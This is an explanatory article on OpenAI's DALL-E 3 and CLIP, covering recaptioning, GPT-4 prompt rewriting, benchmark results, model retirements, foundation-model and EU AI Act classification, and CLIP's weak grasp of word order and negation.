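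The first version of the captioner wrote good captions but tended to leave out details. This is unsurprising, since it had learned from the captions that OpenAI wanted to replace. The researchers then fine-tuned it twice to make two specialised captioners. One learned from a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and OpenAI calls its output "short synthetic captions". The other learned from long descriptions that also covered the surroundings, style, colours and any visible text. Its output is called "descriptive synthetic captions".

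The paper shows three images with all three kinds of text. The table shortens the descriptive captions.

| Picture | Original text | Short synthetic caption | Descriptive synthetic caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathtub | "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" | A white modern bathtub on a wooden floor | Adds a wooden accent wall, three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant |
| Quilt | "is he finished...just about!" | A quilt with an iron on it | Adds an ironing board, pastel patchwork, floral fabric and steam from the iron |
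| Jar | "23 (19 of 30) 1200" | A jar of rhubarb liqueur on pebbles | Describes pieces of rhubarb in a glass jar, waiting for pickling, from bright red to pale green |

The machine-written captions are far more useful than the originals, but they aren't always accurate. The jar contains liqueur in one caption and rhubarb for pickling in the other, so at least one of them is wrong. The captions can also read like property advertisements, describing the bathroom as "luxurious" and the lights as "adding a touch of sophistication".

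OpenAI ran both captioners on every image in its training set, a process called recaptioning. This changes only the text, so the generator learns from the same images as before.

### Did the new captions help?

To test the captions separately from other changes, Betker and colleagues trained three image generators with the same design on the same images. One used only the original captions, one used short synthetic captions 95% of the time, and one used descriptive synthetic captions 95% of the time. Each model trained for 500,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, or about a billion images, counting repeats.

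Each model then generated 50,000 images from test captions. The researchers gave every image a CLIP score, which is its cosine similarity with a caption, multiplied by 100. They ran the comparison once with the original captions and once with descriptive ones.

Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the baseline on the original captions and clearly higher on the descriptive ones. The chart for the original captions covers less than 1.5 points, even with the earlier stages of training included, while the chart for the descriptive captions covers about 2.5 points.

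Betker and colleagues conclude that synthetic captions have no downside for training, which is a strong claim to base on one automatic score. CLIP also both supplied the image embeddings for the captioner and scored the results, so a mistake that CLIP tends to make could go unnoticed in both places. The result with the original captions is less exposed to this problem because people wrote those captions, and it still favoured the synthetic ones.

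### How many original captions to keep

The synthetic captions could share patterns, such as always beginning with "a", that would make the generator work badly on prompts written in people's own style. OpenAI reduced this risk by mixing in some original captions, choosing between the original and the synthetic caption at random, with fixed odds, each time the program sampled an image during training.

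To find the best share of descriptive synthetic captions, the researchers trained four more models, using these captions 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. The 65% model was so far behind on every measure that they stopped training it midway. Among the other three, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave a higher CLIP score, though the scores on the whole chart span only about 0.7 points.

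OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. This was the highest share of synthetic captions in the experiment, and Betker and colleagues report no test with synthetic captions alone. The trend suggests that 100% might have scored higher, but that test might not have revealed the problem that the original captions were meant to prevent.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the design

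Betker and colleagues state that their paper does not cover how OpenAI trained or implemented DALL-E 3. An appendix describes the smaller generators from the caption experiments, and the paper says that DALL-E 3 is a scaled-up version of these with several other improvements. This gives a reasonable outline of the system:

- **Text encoder.** T5-XXL, the largest version of T5, turns the prompt into a series of embeddings.
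- **Denoising network.** A U-Net, a type of network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, removes the noise. Through a mechanism called cross-attention, each region of the latent can draw on the parts of the prompt that bear on it.
- **Autoencoder.** OpenAI borrowed this from the 2022 work on latent diffusion by Robin Rombach and colleagues.
- **Latent decoder.** For DALL-E 3, OpenAI trained its own decoder to turn the finished latent into pixels. It is a second diffusion model, and it improved fine details such as faces and lettering.

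DALL-E 3's decoder is a second diffusion model, which would normally add many steps to generating each image. OpenAI reduced the decoder's steps to two with consistency distillation, a further round of training that teaches a diffusion model to produce its result in fewer steps.

OpenAI did not publish DALL-E 3's size, the number of images in its training set or the computing power it used, and it did not list the model's other improvements. It disclosed in the system card that the captioned images came from public and licensed sources, and that it filtered out the most explicit sexual and violent material and some hate symbols. It made the broad filters less strict than DALL-E 2's and relied more on narrow ones, which left a larger training set.

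The system card also describes a safeguard that works during denoising. If the filter for sexual images flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again, using the filter at each step to steer the image away from whatever might have triggered it. OpenAI reported that, in the launch version, 0.7% of a set of deliberately difficult prompts still led to unintended sexual or borderline images.

### How prompt rewriting worked

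DALL-E 3 was trained mostly on the long descriptions produced by recaptioning, so it worked best with long prompts, but people usually type short ones. OpenAI therefore used GPT-4, its leading language model at the time, to expand users' prompts, which Betker and colleagues call "upsampling".

The DALL-E 3 paper includes the instructions given to GPT-4 for turning short prompts into extremely detailed ones of 15 to 80 words, along with a few sample exchanges for it to imitate. In one sample, the user asks for a frog playing dominoes, and the model answer adds an elderly raccoon as the opponent, a green tablecloth, a jacket and jeans for the frog, and a forest with a large tree. Such additions would probably give a better image to a user with no definite picture in mind, but a user who has one could find them unwelcome.

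Rewriting can also solve problems that the image generator would otherwise have to solve. One test prompt was a badly misspelled sentence beginning "A smafml vessef". GPT-4 interpreted it as describing a small vessel with oars, sails or an engine, and sent DALL-E 3 a clear description of one. Another prompt asked for someone paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. GPT-4 specified who was holding the enormous coin and who was handing over the tiny pizza.

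ChatGPT also rewrote the image description when a user asked to change a picture. If a user asked for a blue light to become red, GPT-4 revised the whole description and DALL-E 3 generated a new image from it, so the rest of the picture could change too. At launch, developers could not edit an existing image with DALL-E 3, although they could with DALL-E 2.

GPT-4 also rewrote every prompt that developers sent through the programming interface, according to OpenAI's guide *What's new with DALL·E-3?*. Developers could not switch this off and could only ask GPT-4, in the prompt itself, to keep to their wording. In the guide's example, GPT-4 expanded a seven-word request for a grid of cubes to 54 words, specifying an isometric perspective and describing the picture as both carefully painted and digitally rendered.

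OpenAI also used rewriting as a safeguard. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and made people more varied when a prompt didn't specify their appearance. Early versions sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human features to nonhuman things.

Researchers who tested DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT or the API were therefore testing GPT-4 as well. If an image was wrong, they could not tell which model caused the error without checking the rewritten prompt.

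### The published scores

Betker and colleagues compared DALL-E 3 with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator from 2023. They used DrawBench, a set of prompts that tests common failures in following instructions, and binding tests, which check whether the right object has the right colour, shape or texture.

| Test | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
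| DrawBench, original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DrawBench, prompts rewritten by GPT-4 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Colour binding | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Shape binding | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Texture binding | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |
| CLIP score on MS-COCO captions | 32.0 | 31.4 | 30.5 |

DALL-E 3 came first on every test, but its lead varied widely. It was more than 20 points ahead of DALL-E 2 on DrawBench and colour binding, and less than 6 points ahead of Stable Diffusion XL on shape binding. The difference in CLIP score was also small. That test used short captions of everyday scenes, which give a generator fewer details to miss. OpenAI did not check whether any of that test's images were in its training data, so some may have been.

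Rewritten prompts raised DrawBench scores by 10.6 points for DALL-E 3, 4.2 for Stable Diffusion XL and 3.4 for DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3's larger gain fits OpenAI's explanation that a model trained on long captions makes better use of long prompts.

GPT-4 with vision graded the DrawBench pictures against the original prompts. Its lenient instructions were not to nitpick, to ignore extra objects and to accept slightly deformed ones, so a "correct" image could still have visible faults. On some kinds of prompt, including counting prompts, the grader did no better than chance, so the researchers also asked people to judge the images.

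Each person saw two images generated from the same caption and chose the better one. The researchers converted the choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The researchers included Midjourney 5.2, a commercial image generator, in three of the four comparisons.

| What people judged | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 5.2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 2 |
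|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 153.3 | −104.8 | −189.5 | – |
| Style | 74.0 | 30.9 | −95.7 | – |
| Coherence | 71.0 | 48.9 | −84.2 | – |
| DrawBench | 61.7 | – | −34.0 | −79.3 |

If OpenAI used the usual scale, people would have chosen DALL-E 3 over Midjourney about 82% of the time for following the prompt, 56% for style and 53% for coherence. Its main advantage was following prompts. The DrawBench scores imply that it would have beaten DALL-E 2 about 69% of the time.

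The prompt-following test used 170 captions that OpenAI had assembled to resemble ordinary use. The judges assessed how well each picture matched GPT-4's full rewrite of the caption. Someone who compared the pictures with their own short request might have chosen differently.

The comparison with DALL-E 2 also can't show how much of the gain came from recaptioning. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, which they lacked the time and computing power to test separately. The three-caption experiment isolates the effect of the captions, but only on smaller models and only by CLIP score. Recaptioning probably helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 21 points on DrawBench it accounts for. Recaptioning also passed some of the captioner's weaknesses on to DALL-E 3, such as unreliable descriptions of where objects are.

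### The end of DALL-E 3

In early 2025, ChatGPT switched to the image generation built into GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images. Developers got the same technology in April 2025 as gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*.

DALL-E 3 remained available for some time after that. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company notified developers on November 14, 2025, that their access to DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 would end in about six months. People could still use the DALL-E GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for making images. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that the DALL-E GPT would end on August 30 and advised users to download any images they wanted to keep. ChatGPT's help page on image features now confirms that OpenAI has retired it.

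The newer models have been retired sooner after release. The dates below come from Neowin, OpenAI's lists of retired models, and OpenAI's *Changelog* of releases for developers.

| Model | Released | End of access for developers |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | May 12, 2026 |
| gpt-image-1 | April 2025 | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | December 2025 | December 1, 2026 |
| gpt-image-2 | April 2026 | February 10, 2027 |
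| GPT-Image-2.5 | September 8, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-Image-2.6 | November 4, 2026 | None announced |

In November 2026, OpenAI was telling developers who still used its older image models to switch to GPT-Image-2.6. The company promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model. A detailed independent test can take longer than that to run and publish, so its results may describe a model that readers can no longer use. Researchers can't run new prompts through DALL-E 3, but they can still re-examine the images and prompts that Betker and colleagues published with their results.

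### What OpenAI has disclosed about the newer models

OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece in sequence. In this respect it was closer to the first DALL-E than to DALL-E 3. OpenAI has published much less about how the later models work.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and tool use to image generation. The system can search the web, develop a basic prompt into a researched one and produce several images from one request. By contrast, GPT-4's rewriting for DALL-E 3 added plausible details but didn't look anything up. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), within 12 hours of its launch Images 2.0 led the Image Arena ranking, which compares image models in general use, by 242 points over Google's Nano Banana 2.

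OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training in a single paragraph. It lists data from the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, whereas the DALL-E 3 card mentioned only public and licensed sources. The new card doesn't describe the architecture, model size or captions, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still uses recaptioning.

According to the card, OpenAI's safeguards include a language model that checks each request before generation begins and a second model, able to reason about both text and images, that checks the generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI also adds an invisible watermark and a record of origin to each image.

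To check the 2.5 image models for dangerous knowledge, OpenAI gave them questions from its language model tests and had them write their reasoning and a final answer inside a picture. It then graded the answer as it would a language model's. Such a test is useful only if the generator can write a good deal of legible text, and DALL-E 3 often added or dropped letters in single words.

GPT-Image-2.6 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI lists animated images and SVG files among the model's new features. An SVG file stores a drawing as a set of shapes, whereas DALL-E 3 could only produce pixels. In OpenAI's 2023 developer guide, DALL-E 3's icons had to be converted to SVG with a separate program. OpenAI doesn't explain in its release entry whether GPT-Image-2.6 writes the shapes directly or converts a finished picture.

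## Do CLIP and DALL-E 3 meet the definition of a foundation model?

CLIP meets every part of the Stanford definition. DALL-E 3 meets its wording on a fairly generous reading, but nobody outside OpenAI could train a new model from it. European Union (EU) law has a different test for a similar category, the general-purpose AI model. Under that test, CLIP is likely outside the category and DALL-E 3 is probably inside it.

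### How CLIP fits

CLIP's training data were broad. The captions came from searches for 500,000 terms, and Radford and colleagues report that the captions contained about as many words as WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train the language model GPT-2.

Whether CLIP's training counts as self-supervised depends partly on terminology. Radford and colleagues cite four earlier papers on learning from images and their accompanying text, which describe their methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. The Stanford definition says only that foundation models "generally" use self-supervision, so CLIP qualifies under any of these terms.

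Developers can adapt CLIP by prompting it, adding a small classifier, or training it further. They can also use its image encoder as a component of another model, as LLaVA's developers did.

CLIP's range of tasks is wide, though counting datasets can exaggerate it. OpenAI tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, which covered reading text, recognising actions in video and working out where a photograph was taken. Radford and colleagues caution that many such datasets don't correspond to a distinct task. A dataset of house numbers clearly tests reading street numbers, but they could not say what real task CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures, measures. On datasets like CIFAR-10, a good score mainly shows that CLIP copes with unfamiliar images.

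CLIP is also unfinished. In training, it learned to match 32,768 photographs with 32,768 captions, a task with little practical use on its own. The model becomes useful once someone supplies a list of captions, adds a classifier or builds it into a larger system.

### The DALL-E 3 model and the system around it

OpenAI used the name DALL-E 3 for both an image generator and the whole service that included it. The definition applies to the generator, because Bommasani and colleagues describe a foundation model as only one component of an AI system. The service's other components included ChatGPT, which rewrote prompts, and automatic checks on prompts and images.

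OpenAI could change the service's behaviour without changing the generator. For example, it scored how well ChatGPT's rewritten prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines on describing people. The score was 60.8 with the original instructions to ChatGPT and 64.0 with better ones. A second rewriting step by a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. All three versions could send their prompts to the same generator. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, partly because extra steps take time.

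Much of what made DALL-E 3 look like a finished product was therefore outside the model. A company could package CLIP the same way, with a search box and a content filter, and CLIP would still be a foundation model.

### Is DALL-E 3 a foundation model?

DALL-E 3 learned from a large and varied collection of captioned images. Its main training task, removing added noise, needed no hand labelling. This is close to self-supervision, although a captioning model wrote most of the captions. The disagreement is mostly about adaptation and how many tasks the model could do.

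A model with closed weights can still be a foundation model under Bommasani and colleagues' definition. OpenAI never released DALL-E 3's weights or let customers fine-tune it, but GPT-3's weights were also closed in 2021, when Bommasani and colleagues gave it as a leading example of a foundation model. They also counted prompting as a form of adaptation, and every DALL-E 3 user could prompt the model.

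One objection to calling DALL-E 3 a foundation model is that it could only produce images. This is a weak objection, because CLIP only produces scores and embeddings. A better version is that a DALL-E 3 prompt changed what was in the picture but not the operation the model performed, whereas a GPT-3 user could ask for different operations on text, such as translating, summarizing or answering a question.

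Whether DALL-E 3 did a wide range of tasks depends on how one counts them. A designer would count a logo, a storyboard and a set of icons as different jobs, but a computer scientist could count them all as text-to-image generation. By that stricter count, sorting pets and reading street signs are also a single task for CLIP, matching images with text. The case for CLIP is still stronger, because other developers have used its embeddings in systems that do quite different things, such as answering questions about a photograph, while DALL-E 3's customers received only the finished image.

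OpenAI offered DALL-E 3 as a finished product. Developers could build it into their own applications through OpenAI's programming interface, so it did serve as a basis for products. But they could not use it to make new task-specific models, which is the kind of use the Stanford paper describes.

The Stanford report's abstract names the first DALL-E as a foundation model, even though OpenAI kept that model's main network private, as it has with DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 therefore seems to qualify too.

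| Part of the definition | CLIP | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data | Yes, 400 million pairs from the web | Yes, though OpenAI did not disclose the amount |
| Self-supervision | Close to it, using captions people had already written | Close to it, using mostly machine-written captions |
| Adaptation | Prompts, classifiers, further training, use as a component | Prompts only, for anyone outside OpenAI |
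| Wide range of tasks | Yes, though many are forms of classification | Yes, if different kinds of picture count as different tasks |
| Unfinished base | Yes | Base for products, but not for outsiders' models |

On balance, DALL-E 3 qualifies as a foundation model, but it is a poor example of one. Most of the doubt comes from OpenAI's decision to restrict access, which affects what other people could do with the model more than what it could have been adapted to do.

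### Do image generators learn general visual skills?

Another argument for DALL-E 3 is that image generators may learn skills that their pictures don't directly show. A network that can draw a dog behind a fence must have learned something about the shapes of dogs and fences, and about how one object hides another. If developers could use that knowledge for other tasks, an image generator would be a foundation model in a much stronger sense.

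In 2023, Clark and Jaini, and separately Li and colleagues, used diffusion models as zero-shot classifiers. The method reuses the error that the network learned to reduce in training. A program adds noise to a photograph, asks the network to predict that noise with the help of each possible caption, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error. In the notation of latent diffusion, the chosen caption is

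$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This is the standard diffusion loss, calculated for one photograph and one caption at a time.

**Example – Sorting pets with an image generator**

A program adds noise to a photograph of a dog 100 times and has the network predict the noise each time. With the caption "a photo of a dog", the average error is 0.21. With "a photo of a cat", it is 0.24. The program chooses "dog", although nobody trained the network to classify anything. (The figures are invented.)

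This method is slow. With 1,000 captions and 100 draws for each, a simple version runs the network 100,000 times for one photograph, whereas CLIP runs its image encoder once. The method also needs direct access to the network's predictions, and OpenAI gave customers only finished images, so outside researchers could not have tried it on DALL-E 3.

*Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as early evidence that generators have hidden visual abilities. It also discusses newer work, including *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). By then, image and video generators could produce pictures that resembled the output of specialised vision tools, such as a map of the distance to each part of a scene. According to Gabeur and colleagues, these pictures still scored below the best results on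 standard tests, partly because the generators did not strictly follow the requested format.

Their own solution was to continue training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its original data with a very small share of vision tasks mixed in. This taught it to answer those tasks with pictures that a program could convert back into measurements. If the prompt asked for the skateboard in pure yellow, for example, the program treated the pixels closest to pure yellow as the skateboard's outline. They called the resulting model Vision Banana.

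For each test, the table compares Vision Banana with the best model that had not trained on that test's data. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Vision Banana | Best comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel of a street scene | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Outlining an object described in words | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Outlining each object separately | 47.5 | 24.6 (OWLv2) |
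| Estimating distance, average of four datasets | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) |

These are strong results for a model originally built to make images, and Vision Banana still makes them about as well as before. People comparing it with Nano Banana Pro preferred Vision Banana's generated images 53.5% of the time and its edits of existing images 47.8% of the time.

Some of the comparisons favor Vision Banana more than they appear to. It used a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to help outline objects separately, and SAM 3 scored 54.1 on that test after training on similar data. On street scenes, a specialist model trained on the test's training images scored 84.2.

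Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had these abilities and that the extra training only unlocked them. The small share of vision data supports this, but a small share of a very large dataset can still contain many examples, so it is hard to know how much the model learned during the extra training.

None of these studies tested DALL-E 3, but their evidence makes it likely that it had some unused visual knowledge, since it was also a large diffusion model trained on captioned images. It accepted only text as input, so nobody could give it a photograph and ask it to outline or measure what was in it. OpenAI might have been able to adapt it to do this but, as far as is publicly known, did not.

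### The EU's general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. According to *Recital 97*, the Act should keep these models separate from AI systems, much as the Stanford authors separate a model from the products around it.

The Act's definition borrows heavily from the Stanford one. It mentions large amounts of data and self-supervision at scale, and it covers models that developers can integrate into various other systems. The main difference is that a general-purpose AI model must already show "significant generality" and be able to perform many distinct tasks competently, while a Stanford foundation model only has to be adaptable to such tasks.

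"Significant generality" is difficult to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler indication. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication
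- it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission had first proposed $10^{22}$ operations. It raised the figure because it considered several of the smaller models behind the original proposal unrepresentative, as they came from universities and other non-commercial groups.

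The European Commission acknowledges that image generators usually have a narrower range of uses than language models. It still counts them as general-purpose AI models because they can produce many kinds of picture and so can serve many distinct tasks. Its earlier set of answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, also says that a model working in a single medium can be general enough to qualify.

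The two conditions are not conclusive. A model that meets them falls outside the category if it can do only a narrow task, and the Commission's example is filling in damaged parts of images. A model that fails them can still qualify if it is unusually general. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### How much computing power did CLIP need?

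The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating training compute from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is how many seconds they ran, $H$ is the peak speed of each chip, and $U$ is the share of that speed they achieved.

OpenAI trained the largest vision transformer version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, on 256 of Nvidia's V100 chips for 12 days, or 1,036,800 seconds. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second. If every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would be

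$$256 \times 1{,}036{,}800 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22}$$

This is about a third of the Commission's threshold, and it is an upper limit, because chips rarely reach their peak speed. At 50% of peak speed, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the figure falls to $1.7 \times 10^{22}$. To make its best model, OpenAI also gave ViT-L/14 one extra pass through the data with larger images, each with 2.25 times as many patches. If the 12 days don't include that pass, it would add roughly 7%.

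The Commission has another formula, for language models, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Replacing tokens with image patches gives a rough check on CLIP. The image encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters, and in the main training run it processed 256 patches from each of 400 million images 32 times. This gives about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and the smaller text encoder would add little. This estimate is lower partly because OpenAI saved memory by repeating some calculations, which used chip time but which the Commission does not count.

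One other version of CLIP, RN50x64, comes closer to the threshold. It has a different kind of image encoder and took 18 days to train on 592 chips. At peak speed, the chips would have performed $1.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations, slightly over the threshold. At 50% of peak speed, they would have performed $5.8 \times 10^{22}$. They would have had to average about 87% of peak speed to reach the threshold.

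CLIP fails the second condition because it doesn't generate language, images or video, so the compute figure hardly matters. A newer encoder trained with a hundred times more computing power would fail for the same reason. Someone could still argue that CLIP is general enough to qualify as an exception, but it would be hard to show that it performs a wide range of tasks competently, because its results are uneven. For example, it is weak at counting objects and classifying satellite images.

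### Where DALL-E 3 falls

DALL-E 3 clearly meets the condition on output. For compute, the Commission's examples include an unnamed image diffusion model with one billion parameters. That model trained for 200,000 chip-hours, which the Commission converts to about $10^{23}$ operations. DALL-E 3 was OpenAI's leading image generator in 2023 and probably needed at least as much, so it was probably a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, because the company has not published the model's training compute.

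The classification had little time to affect DALL-E 3. The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they had already put on the EU market into compliance. OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 in 2026, before that deadline.

A successor to DALL-E 3 that counts as a new model and was released after August 2, 2025 has to comply from its release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a new name does not always mean a new model. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its later image generators to tell which had their own pre-training run.

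### What depends on the label

In law, the label decides whether a company has to disclose anything. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the main duties of a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request
- tell developers who build on the model what it can do and where its limits are
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
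- publish a summary of the training data.

This would be a real change for an image generator like DALL-E 3. The documentation for developers has to cover the model's architecture, its size and the source of its training data, and OpenAI published little of this information. The public still wouldn't see most of it, because only the summary of the training data has to be published.

The Act places lighter duties on providers of open models. If CLIP did fall under the Act, OpenAI could probably avoid the documentation duties, since anyone can download the weights and read about the design. OpenAI would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

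The label does not require a company to show that its model is accurate. The European Commission requires tests for serious risks only from suppliers of models "with systemic risk", a category that normally begins at $10^{25}$ operations, about 300 times the upper estimate for CLIP ViT-L/14. The supplier of an image generator could therefore meet every duty that applies to an ordinary general-purpose model even if the generator draws the wrong number of objects.

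For engineers, access to the model matters much more than whether it counts as a foundation model. A developer who finds that CLIP confuses two products can fine-tune it or train a classifier on its embeddings, and can keep using the same version for years. DALL-E 3 developers with a similar problem could only reword the prompt or reject bad images, and they had to switch models when OpenAI withdrew it.

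## Does CLIP understand how the words in a caption fit together?

CLIP understands only weakly how the words in a caption fit together. It is good at recognising which things a caption and a picture have in common, but it does little better than guessing when two captions use the same words in a different order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP has similar trouble with spatial relations, negation ("no dog"), and attribute binding, which means linking each attribute to the right object, such as red to the cube and blue to the sphere.

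### Why the training lets CLIP ignore word order

For each image in a training batch, the 32,767 wrong captions belong to other images. If the image shows a horse eating grass, a few of those captions might mention a horse, but one with the same words in a different order is very unlikely. An encoder that registers only "horse", "eating" and "grass" can usually find the true caption, and registering what is eating what would barely help it do so.

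The loss function leads to the same conclusion. If the text encoder produces the same embedding for both horse captions, the loss doesn't increase in an ordinary batch, because the batch doesn't include the reversed caption. If the training program added it, the two captions would tie, and the true one could never have a probability above 0.5. The true caption would then add at least −log 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss, and the encoder could lower that minimum only by using word order.

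Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much word order matters by shuffling all the words in MS-COCO's captions. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the photographs with the original captions and 34.1% with the shuffled ones. They describe such losses as marginal, but CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers. Some of that loss may have come from the shuffled text looking unlike anything in CLIP's training data. Still, CLIP could often find the right caption among thousands even when the words were shuffled, so the task evidently requires little grammar.

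### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test from pairs of captions with the same words, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". Four experts wrote 400 such pairs and found a photograph for each caption. A model scores all four combinations of photograph and caption, and the researchers calculate three results:

- The text score is the share of examples in which the model picks the right caption for both photographs.
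- The image score is the share in which it picks the right photograph for both captions.
- The group score is the share in which it does both.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

On each of the first two scores, random guessing succeeds 1 time in 4, because two 50-50 choices must both be right. For the group score, both true pairs must score higher than both false ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible rankings, or 1 time in 6.

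CLIP's image score is well below chance. This can happen because a model that scores the same photograph higher for both captions always gets the example wrong, while random guessing would sometimes get it right. CLIP's image score was zero on examples whose two photographs came from the same series and showed much the same people and background.

CLIP did well on one group of 26 examples, with a text score of 80.8%, slightly above the 76.9% for people. These examples include "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where reordering also changes the words themselves, so a list of words is almost enough to tell the captions apart.

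Winoground also tests other skills. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. A wrong answer on these may have little to do with word order. Winoground is also too small, with only 400 examples, to show reliably which relations cause the most trouble.

### ARO

Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed a much larger test, called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. For the first two parts, they used photographs in which people had already labelled the objects, attributes and relations. A program cropped each photograph to two objects, wrote a true caption from the labels and swapped two of its parts to make a false one. For the third part, the model had to pick the original caption over four reordered versions.

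| Part of ARO | Example of a false caption | Chance | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | "the tree is behind the dog" | 50% | 59% |
| Attributes | "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% |
| Word order, MS-COCO captions | Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 20% | 46% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 20% | 59% |

The score for relations is an average over 48 relations. CLIP was right 49% of the time on both "to the left of" and "to the right of" (7,741 cases each), which is about chance. It scored 57% on "eating", though with fewer than 30 cases. The higher scores on word order show that order has some effect on CLIP's choices, but CLIP often ranked a scrambled caption above the original.

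### Negation

A search engine built on CLIP may return yellow coats when someone searches for "not a yellow coat" (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Is CLIP ideal?*). Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* using NegBench, a test of about 79,000 examples. In one part, the model picks the correct description from four options. CLIP scored 39% on MS-COCO photographs and 32% on video clips, compared with 25% for guessing.

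On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption described what was present, but only 3% of the time, much worse than guessing, when it described what was absent. These results are consistent with CLIP using the nouns in a caption and ignoring the word "not".

**Example – A dog and no cat**

A photograph shows a dog on a sofa. The correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong captions is "This image does not include a dog". If CLIP's text encoder ignores "not", CLIP chooses the wrong caption because only that one mentions something in the picture. The better CLIP recognises dogs, the more reliably it would make this mistake.

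In another part of NegBench, the model searches for a photograph that matches a description. CLIP placed the right photograph in its top five in 54.8% of searches, but this fell to 48.0% when the description also included a statement about something absent. The drop is smaller here because the rest of the description still describes the photograph.

Alhamoud and colleagues also tested two medical models that match images with text. The models first chose between two conditions for a chest X-ray, and then between the presence and absence of one condition. Accuracy was lower on the second task, by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH. Radiology reports often state what a scan does not show, so this weakness would be a serious fault in a tool for searching medical images.

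### Captions that give away the answer

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that many false captions in ARO and two other tests make no sense or have bad grammar. One example is "the grass is eating the horse", which a person can guess is false without seeing the photograph. The paper also tests two models that receive only the captions, one (Vera) that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. On 9 of 10 existing test tasks, these text-only models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

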